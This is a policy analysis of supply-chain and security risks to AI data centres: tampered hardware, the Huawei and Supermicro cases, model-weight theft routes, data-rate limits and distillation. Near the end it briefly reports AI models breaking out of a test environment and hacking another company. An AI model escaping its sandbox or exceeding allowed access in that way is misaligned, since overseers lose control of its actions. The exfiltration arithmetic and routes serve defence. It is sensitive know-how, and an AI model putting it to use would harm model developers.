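A ban on Chinese-made hardware does not address tampering in other countries. IAPS considers hardware manufactured in China especially risky but warns that products from elsewhere may also be susceptible. *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, an article from the think tank CSIS, favours tighter restrictions on Chinese suppliers but warns that moving production is not enough, because Chinese parts can still arrive inside devices assembled in Vietnam, Malaysia or Mexico, and older Chinese equipment stays in use.

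### Why sabotage may need no outgoing channel

Sabotage, unlike spying, does not require a device to send data out. A device could shut down on a set date, or after a set number of hours in use, without contacting anyone, so blocking its traffic in either direction would not prevent the shutdown.

A timer is a poor weapon for a government, though. Whoever sets it at the factory must guess years ahead when a shutdown would be useful, and cannot call it off if relations improve. The same model may go to hundreds of customers, some of them in China, and the rest would learn of the danger from the first failures. To save a shutdown for a crisis, the attacker must be able to send a signal at the time, which isolation and blocked maintenance links can prevent. Without a return channel, the attacker also cannot confirm where the device is or whether it still works.

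The boldest public claim about sabotage, made in the Gladstone AI study and reported by TIME, is that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The public version omits the method, so outsiders cannot judge whether it involves a Chinese part or an intruder with the right tools. The study also mentions a real attack on a component that would have taken a data centre offline for months if it had succeeded. It names neither the component nor the company, and nothing made public shows that the attack used Chinese equipment.

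### An optical transceiver

All the data on a link passes through the transceivers at either end, but a transceiver can do little with it. An 800-gigabit-per-second transceiver handles 100 gigabytes every second, far more than it can store. It has no network address of its own. It can send signals only to the switch or server it is plugged into and along the fibre, which usually leads to another transceiver in the same building.

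To steal data, a malicious module would have to pick out something small, such as a password or an encryption key, and insert it into the traffic for a second malicious device to collect. Fibre that runs between buildings is more exposed because someone outside could tap it.

Encryption removes most of this danger. If the switch encrypts data before passing it to the module, the module receives only scrambled bits. Switches can also attach a code that only the two ends can compute, so the receiver rejects any data the module has changed. Many data centre switches have these functions, but operators often leave the fastest links inside a cluster unencrypted to avoid delay and expense.

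Encryption does not stop a transceiver from switching off its laser. If all the transceivers in a cluster of 18,500 failed together and each took five minutes to replace, the work would take about 1,500 hours. Twenty technicians on eight-hour shifts would need nearly ten days, if the operator had enough spares. China might also withhold replacements. Blocking the manufacturer's remote maintenance would not help much, since a transceiver has no remote connection of its own and gets its updates through the switch. The operator can control those updates, but not a function already built into the transceiver when it was delivered.

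An origin ban would therefore protect better against sabotage through transceivers than against spying through them. Buying from several suppliers would give some of the same protection. A fault in one company's modules would still interrupt a training run that used the whole cluster, but the operator could restart the run on the part of the cluster that still worked.

### A server management controller

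A baseboard management controller is much more useful to an attacker because it can control its server and usually has its own network connection. A malicious controller could receive commands, change how the server starts and send data back, all without help from another device.

The usual precaution is to put the controllers on a separate network that has no route to the internet, and to let administrators reach it only through a few closely watched machines. This blocks direct commands from outside and any direct reply. A controller could still tamper with its server's start-up software, and the compromised server could then send data over the main network, so operators also need to restrict what the servers can contact.

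Encrypting network traffic protects less against a malicious controller than against a malicious transceiver, because the server has to decrypt data to work on it. Some recent processors and accelerators can keep data encrypted in memory, which limits what a controller could read but would not stop it from turning the server off. Some operators also add a security chip that checks firmware against an approved version before the server starts. The chip can detect later changes to the firmware, but not a malicious function already in the approved version.

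The origin of a management controller is often hard to determine. The Taiwanese company Aspeed designs the chip in many servers, the American company AMI supplies much of the firmware, and a factory in China may assemble the board. In June 2025 CISA added a flaw in AMI's firmware to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting. The flaw let an intruder take over a controller without a valid login. An origin ban would not have excluded this firmware, but an isolated management network would have kept most intruders from reaching it.

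### A power inverter

An inverter handles no model data, so the main danger is sabotage. In many battery backup systems, power flows through the inverter all the time, and a bypass switch connects the servers directly to the grid if the inverter fails. An attacker would have to disable both the inverter and the bypass to cut the power, or disable the inverter during a grid failure. An inverter that supplied the wrong voltage might damage equipment, although protective devices should limit the damage.

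Larger batteries and solar panels on a data centre site use inverters that work alongside the grid, and manufacturers often connect to these inverters over the internet. Blocking that connection removes the easiest way to send a shutdown command, but maintenance then has to be done on site.

The same attack could also target inverters outside the site. PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* cites simulations in which an attack on 3 gigawatts of inverters could have significant effects on Europe's power grid. That is about the largest sudden loss that European grid operators plan for. A data centre with no Chinese inverters would be as exposed to a resulting blackout as its neighbours and would have to rely on its batteries and generators. Restricting what the data centre's operator buys cannot fix this, though a national measure such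 as the FCC's inverter listing could reduce the danger as new models replaced old ones.

*Solar sector proposes solutions to mitigate critical cybersecurity risks*, from the trade group SolarPower Europe, recommends limiting remote control of solar installations from outside the European Union. This limit on access would apply to American manufacturers as well as Chinese ones. It would fail if an inverter contained an undocumented mobile radio, which would bypass the operator's firewall. Reuters raised this possibility in 2025.

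### The communication devices reported in Chinese inverters

In May 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that US energy officials had found unexplained communication equipment in some Chinese-made inverters. One source said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Utilities normally install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, according to Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters*.

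The public still cannot check the Reuters report. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries officials had examined. pv magazine India's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) said it could not verify the findings. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the Reuters article was "short on fact and long on innuendo" and wanted named sources and more detail.

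An undocumented communication device could be a backdoor, or it could be left over from a version of the product that the maker sold with mobile monitoring. A teardown with model numbers and firmware analysis could show which explanation is correct, but officials have not published one. The report is therefore a stronger reason to check inverters for such devices than to draw a conclusion about who put them there.

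There is better evidence that a supplier can shut down inverters through ordinary remote access. In November 2024, someone in China reportedly disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere, an episode linked to a commercial dispute between the suppliers Deye and Sol-Ark. This required no hidden device, and blocking the maker's connection would probably have protected an operator from a remote command.

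DW reports that there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid, but quotes the cybersecurity expert Swantje Westphal as saying the threat is real. When Reuters reported in mid-2026 that the FCC was drafting restrictions on inverters, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected that the US was overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing Chinese companies (Ma (2026), in *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*). The embassy's statement did not explain the devices.

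### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

The most famous allegation about data centre hardware is Bloomberg's October 2018 report that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on motherboards of the American server company Supermicro during manufacture. The targets supposedly included Apple, Amazon and US government agencies. According to SecurityWeek's *UK, US Security Agencies Deny Investigating Chinese Spy Chips*, Bloomberg had worked on the story for a year and relied on 17 sources.

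The companies denied it in unusually specific terms. Bloomberg had cited three senior Apple insiders who said the company found malicious chips in 2015. Apple replied that it had never found any such chips or hardware manipulation in its servers, as quoted by HSToday. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had no reason to doubt the companies, according to ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial*. Supermicro later announced that an outside firm had examined its boards and found no malicious hardware.

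Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, considered the attack plausible but did not believe Bloomberg's report, because a photograph would have appeared by then if anyone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers. Schneier also noted easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor to networking equipment. Changing the firmware, for example, leaves nothing extra on the board to photograph.

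Bloomberg returned to the subject in *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), which described three older incidents. In 2010 the Pentagon reportedly found thousands of its servers sending network data to China because of code hidden in chips that handled start-up. In 2014 Chinese hackers allegedly entered Intel's network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI allegedly warned several companies about an extra chip on one manufacturer's equipment.

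Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and quoted the National Security Agency as saying it could not confirm the incident. Government agencies declined to comment for the article, but several technology employees told Bloomberg that the FBI had briefed them (Data Center Dynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story*). Intel acknowledged a much smaller problem in another company's software, on two systems in an isolated part of Intel's network.

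After eight years, nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The FBI may have warned companies about a real suspicion, but a warning is weaker evidence than an examination of a board, and the reports cannot establish that the hardware attack took place. Some policy work still treats the attack as established. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), for example, lists the 2018 case as a supply chain attack on data centres. CSIS is more careful and discusses what the case would show if it were true.

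Supermicro is American, so an origin ban based on a company's headquarters would have allowed its boards, while one based on the place of production would have excluded those made in China. Neither ban would have stopped the alleged attack on Intel, which came through a software update.

### Britain's examination of Huawei equipment

Britain has published results from years of testing a Chinese supplier's products, and no other government has published anything comparable. From 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury examined Huawei's telecoms equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff held high-level British security clearances and an outside auditor checked its independence from Huawei each year. An oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on the results.

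The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* describes default passwords, weak cryptography and other basic errors in Huawei's products, many of them serious. Flaws in some broadband equipment led British operators to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major problem in the process, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code. The board's *Annual Report 2019* had found no material progress on earlier problems. A later report noted considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

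The NCSC nevertheless believed that the defects described in the 2020 report came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. It said a range of attackers could exploit them, but it knew of no case in Britain where anyone had. It added that most British operators had designed their networks so that outsiders could not easily communicate with the vulnerable equipment, which made exploitation harder.

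Supporters of a ban can reply that accidental flaws are as useful to a spy as deliberate ones, and easier to deny. China's vulnerability-disclosure law may also give the state early knowledge of flaws in Chinese products. This is a reasonable argument for avoiding suppliers with poor security, but a weaker one for excluding suppliers by nationality, since other countries' companies also ship badly written firmware.

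CSIS also cites a 2019 audit by the security company Finite State, which found many backdoor-like weaknesses in Huawei firmware and no similar ones in the Western equipment it compared, and a report that Vodafone's security team found maintenance interfaces in Huawei equipment that could allow lasting access. Vodafone responded that the supposed backdoor was Telnet, a common diagnostic protocol, and that nobody could have reached it from the internet. Maintenance access of this kind is a real risk, but the dispute shows that people can easily describe the same function as a backdoor or a service tool. Zbtlink defended a hidden program in much the same way in 2026, though it had far less justification for hiding it.

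### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Hackers linked to the Chinese state have broken into American networks many times, and the public evidence does not show that the two best-known campaigns depended on Chinese-made equipment.

Volt Typhoon is more relevant to sabotage. The group entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. CISA, NSA and FBI's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* warned that it might be preparing for disruptive attacks. The group hid behind hundreds of hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the vast majority were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. MITRE's *KV Botnet Activity* also lists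 DrayTek, a Taiwanese company, among the manufacturers.

Volt Typhoon mainly used existing system functions inside its victims' networks instead of installing malware, according to guidance from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. This method does not require a backdoor installed at the factory.

Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into telecoms networks, also had considerable success exploiting known flaws. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) lists flaws in equipment from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Investigators had not seen the hackers use any previously unknown flaw. After gaining control of the American routers, the hackers opened new remote connections, copied passing traffic and built tunnels to carry it away.

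The agencies call the hackers' first point of entry a critical information gap, so Chinese-made equipment could have played a part in some intrusions. The documents also identify the devices' brands but not where they were made, so some of the Cisco or NetGear devices may have been assembled in China. But the weaknesses the agencies describe were in the software or came from a lack of updates, so they would have existed wherever the devices were assembled.

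These campaigns are a reason to take Chinese sabotage seriously, but they weaken the case for putting a ban first. A state that can enter through an old American router has less need to hide something in a major Chinese exporter's products and risk exposing the company. Even so, the public record probably understates attacks through components, because investigators are more likely to notice a break-in through a known flaw than a function hidden in a chip. If an AI data centre replaces old equipment and installs updates promptly, attackers might also turn to the supply chain instead.

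pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) argues that an inverter's origin becomes "functionally irrelevant" once an attacker is inside a plant's control system. It would rather see spending on intrusion detection and records that investigators can use afterwards. The argument holds for an attacker who is already inside. It does not cover the case that worries supporters of a ban, in which the inverter is how the attacker gets in.

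### Can tests detect a tampered chip?

In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy published one of the most realistic tests so far. They had four finished chips, made with 90- to 28-nanometre processes, and their design files. One team made 40 small changes to the files so that they no longer matched the chips. Another team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to look for the differences.

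The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the one with the smallest features. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. Cells are the small standard blocks from which designers build a chip. At the same rate, a chip with a hundred times as many cells would produce about 50,000 false alarms for experts to examine.

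These results are encouraging for management controllers, which often use chips from older production lines. They are less informative about AI accelerators, whose features are far smaller. The test also assumed that the design files were trustworthy, so it can detect something a factory added but not a backdoor the designer included in those files. A buyer of Chinese-designed chips would usually have to rely on the supplier for the files.

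The method destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. Suppose an attacker altered 1 percent of the units in a large batch. Even if the test never missed an altered chip, examining 20 random units would give the buyer only an 18 percent chance of finding one. The buyer would have to examine about 300 units to raise the chance to 95 percent. An attacker who altered only the servers going to a particular customer could avoid the sample altogether.

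Researchers are also developing inspection methods that leave the device intact, for example by measuring its power use or electrical response and comparing it with a trusted unit. The buyer needs a trusted unit for this, and small differences between genuine units make subtle changes hard to detect. These methods work best for checking whether a device has changed since an earlier inspection.

Inspectors can check firmware more completely than chips. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) asked Huawei for its source code, built the software from it and compared the result with what was running in British networks. By the end of 2019 it had confirmed a match for eight product builds. A match showed that the inspected code was the code in use, but not that the inspectors had understood all of it. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that each match still required a special project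 and was not a product of Huawei's normal production process.

### Testing all equipment, whatever its origin

Some analysts would apply the same tests to every supplier. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that insecure inverters can come from anywhere and that reactive bans are not enough. It wants baseline requirements for all critical infrastructure components, which could include mandatory firmware audits and certification by trusted outside firms. It also expects China to keep evading bans aimed at one country. Universal tests might catch flaws like the one in AMI's firmware, which a rule based on origin would not address.

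Supporters of a ban reply that a test covers the device only as it was that day, and an update can replace its firmware the following week. Britain's experience strongly supports this objection. The HCSEC Oversight Board complained that Huawei's patches changed a large proportion of each product. British operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse each one separately. Huawei's faulty repair of its broadband equipment also shows how an update can accidentally add a serious flaw.

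An operator could refuse every update until a laboratory had tested it. The equipment would then run only tested software, but known flaws would stay open for longer, and Salt Typhoon exploited known flaws. Testing urgent fixes faster would shorten the delay but give the laboratory less time to examine them. Banning Chinese makers would not remove this problem for the remaining suppliers, although the companies writing the updates would not be subject to Chinese law.

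Testing on this scale also needs staff who are hard to find. HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year, all of one company's products. An AI data centre contains equipment from many suppliers, some of which may refuse to hand over source code. A government could start with management controllers and switches, where a backdoor would do the most damage, and leave simpler equipment for later.

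Britain eventually chose a ban. In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new US sanctions, which cut Huawei off from American chip technology. Huawei had already begun to replace American components after earlier restrictions, and HCSEC had warned that examining the redesigned hardware would take more effort and might mean evaluating fewer products. The new sanctions made it harder for Britain to rely on testing, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer manage the risk of Huawei's future products with enough confidence.

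Testing is more practical for equipment whose firmware rarely changes. An operator can leave a working transceiver on the same version for years with little danger, because nobody can reach it directly over the internet. A router or a management controller needs regular security updates, so its test results go out of date much sooner.

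## How model weights could be stolen and which rule would prevent it

A backdoor in a server is only one way to steal a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to get at the weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Attackers had already used most of them against other targets. Only a few involve tampered equipment, and the rest range from cracked passwords and bribed employees to soldiers taking over the building. A ban on Chinese hardware would therefore leave most of the routes open, though the list does not rank them by which a Chinese intelligence service would prefer.

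### Why weights are worth stealing

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. In 2024, running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

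Weights are also easier to guard than the research behind them, because they have to be copied out as a large file, whereas an engineer can explain a technique in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leak could save a rival years of work.

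### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks of hardware and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with built-in protections |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | A security review of each supplier |
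| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Reputable, independent suppliers with no allegations of espionage against them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | An audit of the source code in all hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

None of these tests mentions China. The SL3 test would presumably exclude Huawei, but a Chinese transceiver maker that nobody has accused of spying might pass. A supporter of a ban could reply that no company subject to China's National Intelligence Law is truly independent. The SL5 test would exclude most suppliers, including American ones.

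Hardware sourcing is a small part of each level. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A developer could replace every Chinese part, and its weights would still be easy to steal if hundreds of employees could copy them.

AI companies do not publish their security level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers had almost finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt.

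The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

### Intrusion over the network

A hacker can exploit a software flaw or steal an employee's login, then move through the network to a machine that can read the weights. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. An origin ban would not stop this kind of attack unless the flaw was in a banned device.

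Rules about which customers or staff a data centre may accept would not stop it either, because the hacker is not a customer or a member of staff. The useful access controls are those on connections, such as requiring physical security keys to log in and keeping the machines that hold the weights on a separate network.

Limiting contractors' access can also help. Hackers based in China used a login they had stolen from a subcontractor to breach the US Office of Personnel Management, compromising tens of millions of security-clearance records. An operator can restrict which machines a contractor's login can reach and for how long. At SL3, RAND would bar all outside services from accessing the weights.

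### Insiders

Employees may already have the access that a hacker has to gain. An origin ban on equipment does nothing to stop them, so preventing insider theft depends entirely on access controls. Screening people by nationality or past employer would miss many potential thieves, partly because a recruiter can hide that they work for China. RAND explains that a recruiter could approach an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast and propose a scheme that would supposedly slow it down. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. Excluding Chinese citizens would also harm American AI companies, which employ many researchers from China.

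It is more effective to make sure that nobody can copy the weights alone. At SL3, employees would work through software that lets them run or adjust a model without reading its weights directly. RAND suggests exceptions for limited numbers of people:

- up to 100 could run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data they get out
- up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network
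- up to 20 could make full copies, and each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access. Others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical. But such limits apply to every employee, so they would also hinder an American recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

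### Physical access

A technician at the racks could attach a device or carry out a disk. A USB cable sold openly for $180 can give someone full remote control of the computer it connects to. Guards, escorts, searches for unauthorised devices and sealed USB ports make this harder. An origin ban doesn't cover devices a technician brings in, because it applies to what the operator buys.

Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that runs approved code. In 2024 the versions available for GPUs did not protect against an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

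Neither rule helps much if the host government sends in soldiers, as Myanmar's army did at data centres across the country during the 2021 coup. The best protection is to keep the most valuable weights somewhere else. The 2025 VEU conditions only partly required this, because an operator could still keep the weights of advanced closed models outside allied countries if the site met the security requirements and an American or allied company owned or ran it.

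### Tampered equipment

An origin ban is most useful against equipment altered in a Chinese factory. A component can be used to steal weights only if it can read them unencrypted, so the main concerns are accelerators, servers, management controllers and some network cards. Banning Chinese electrical transformers might help prevent sabotage, but it would do almost nothing to prevent weight theft.

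Banning Chinese-made hardware would also leave data centres exposed to malicious code hidden in other countries' products. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers hid such code in an American company's software and reached customers including Microsoft, Intel and the Pentagon. Access controls cannot remove a hidden function from a server, but they could restrict its ability to send model weights out of the data centre.

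### The limit on outgoing data

Most of these routes end with a large amount of data leaving over a network. BIS tried to control that step in paragraph 15 of the 2025 VEU conditions, which required the operator to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. The operator then had to work out the data rate each interface needed for its legitimate purpose and cap it at that rate.

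The approved rate could be high enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, but the interface then also had to be a narrow API, meaning that it accepted only a few well-defined kinds of request, such as a question to the model. The operator had to secure this API against attempts to extract the model.

If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in six months at a steady rate of about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection. One 800-gigabit-per-second link could move the whole file in ten seconds.

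A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, which takes a quarter of the space if the original uses sixteen. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink a terabyte to 62.5 gigabytes.

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 62.5 gigabytes |
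|---|---|---|
| 800 gigabits a second (one fast link inside a cluster) | 10 seconds | Under 1 second |
| 10 gigabits a second (a fast connection between sites) | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 63 kilobytes a second (the six-month threshold) | 6 months | 11 days |
| 1.6 kilobytes a second (RAND's example for SL4, 5 percent of the weights a year) | 20 years | 15 months |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example for one SL3 interface) | 285 years | 18 years |

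An operator that applied the six-month test to the full file size could therefore lose a useful copy in less than two weeks. RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than their actual size.

Training depends on fast links between accelerators, so operators have to limit transfer speeds where data leaves the group of machines that hold the weights. A tampered transceiver inside the cluster could still handle the weights at full speed, but they could leave the building only as fast as the limit allowed. A hidden radio could bypass the limit, which is one reason to search for unauthorised devices.

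The devices that enforce the limit become some of the most important equipment on the site. At SL4, RAND wants operators to enforce the limit in hardware, for example with cables of limited bandwidth, so that a hacker who controls the software cannot remove it. For protecting weights, an origin rule makes most sense for these devices and the servers that decrypt the weights. Replacing a few devices at the exit would also cost much less than replacing every transceiver in a cluster.

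Data-rate limits are harder to apply to a model that serves the public. At about four characters per token, 63 kilobytes a second allows roughly 16,000 tokens a second, enough for about 300 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. A popular chatbot sends far more than that, so under paragraph 15 its operator would have had to rely on the narrow API. RAND's SL4 example would allow a site with a one-terabyte model only about 400 tokens a second, enough for eight people at the same speed.

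The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use. The first view is easier to defend for a site that only trains models. At a site that also runs models for the public, the operator has to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume, since a thief could disguise pieces of the weights as answers. RAND suggests looking for large amounts of output that people cannot read.

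Developers also need to move weights legitimately, for example when they open a new site, and a thief could try to disguise a theft as one of these transfers. Requiring several people to approve each copy makes that harder. A speed limit does little to protect an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. Someone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key.

### Known leaks and intrusions

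The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but people have leaked them. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and they appeared on the open internet within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both companies had handed over the weights voluntarily, so stricter limits on who could keep a copy might have prevented the leaks, but a ban on Chinese equipment would have made no difference.

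Other known cases involve information besides weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. According to IAPS, the company chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the hacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding, who had ties to Chinese technology firms, had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working for the company, so he did not need a backdoor.

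The Gladstone AI study also mentions an attack on an American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. TIME's account does not identify the company, the attackers or what they took. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two weaknesses that could have let a state steal weights, one of which staff had reported internally months before anyone dealt with it. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

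In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). The company was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue and hacked another tech company*, 2026). Rules based on a person's nationality or a customer's headquarters cannot stop an AI intruder, but limits on what a system can connect to still apply.

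In October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents reportedly entered through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached its model weights or source code. If so, the separation between its business systems and its models worked. But the speed of the intrusion suggests that suppliers' software is a serious risk, and an origin ban on hardware would not cover it.

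No public account of these cases identifies Chinese-made hardware as the entry point. The attack Gladstone describes is the least clear of them because its method is unknown.

### What the lack of known hardware cases proves

Supporters of a ban can reply that the absence of known hardware cases proves little. A state that had hidden a working backdoor in a server would try hard to keep it secret, and a company that lost its weights might never find out how. RAND supports part of this argument. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, so RAND warns that analysing only detected attacks would underestimate what capable states can do.

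Victims may also keep quiet about attacks they detect, as OpenAI did in 2023. Most AI companies do not have to report such incidents, and IAPS wants the US government to change this through its planned rule on cyber incidents and its purchasing requirements. IAPS also wants companies to share near misses. These reports could eventually show whether attackers are using hardware, which cannot be determined from public information.

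But insiders and software intrusions may also have gone undiscovered, so the possibility of undiscovered backdoors does not show that hardware deserves priority. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of how feasible supply chain attacks are, and disagreed more about the abilities of states than about those of criminals. The hawks' point about undiscovered backdoors justifies caution about the few components that can read weights, but it is a weaker reason to replace equipment that cannot read them.

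### Distillation

The best-documented way Chinese companies have obtained American AI capabilities is distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, which does not involve stealing weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account might not catch this activity.

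In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. The same month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

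Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distilling their models. Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but the developers' traffic figures are not enough to show this. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a model's ability came from a rival model's answers and how much from its developer's own research.

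An origin ban has no effect on distillation, because the questions and answers pass through the service as the developer intended. A limit on outgoing data would be little more effective, because ten billion tokens of answers come to about 40 gigabytes of text, which could leave in a week at 63 kilobytes a second. The VEU conditions explicitly allowed operators to offer access to models through an API.

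Checking customers' identities is the most relevant control, but Anthropic already had regional restrictions, and the Chinese companies allegedly evaded them with false accounts. Better checks would have to cover resellers and look for similar questions across many accounts. Distillation gives a rival less than theft would, because the rival still needs chips to train an imitation, which may lack some of the original's abilities.

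## Chinese use of US chips and the deployment of models

A Chinese developer that distils an American model still needs chips to train the imitation and run it for users, and many Chinese developers rent American chips. A ban on Chinese equipment would not affect these rentals. In May, Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that such rentals were legal even at sites inside the United States. Since November, large rentals at foreign sites have needed a licence under section 744.24.

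### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Most public figures describe single contracts and come from journalists' sources, so they cannot be added into a reliable total. In one of the largest contracts, from December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, according to Tan. That many chips is about 45 times the licensing threshold.

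INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation at an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Tan, who takes this figure from a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025, considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. But if the chips were B200s, they could repeat the main training of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks.

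State-linked customers are harder to count. Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. The number appears to come from a 2024 Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents. A tender shows what an organisation wanted to buy, so some of the eleven may never have gained access to the technology.

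Tan expects the Southeast Asian data centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, with much of the computing going to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. Shortly before the BIS rule appeared, Nvidia was reportedly imposing a quota on overseas cloud partners that required 51 percent of their business to be non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The quota suggests that some partners were renting mostly to Chinese customers.

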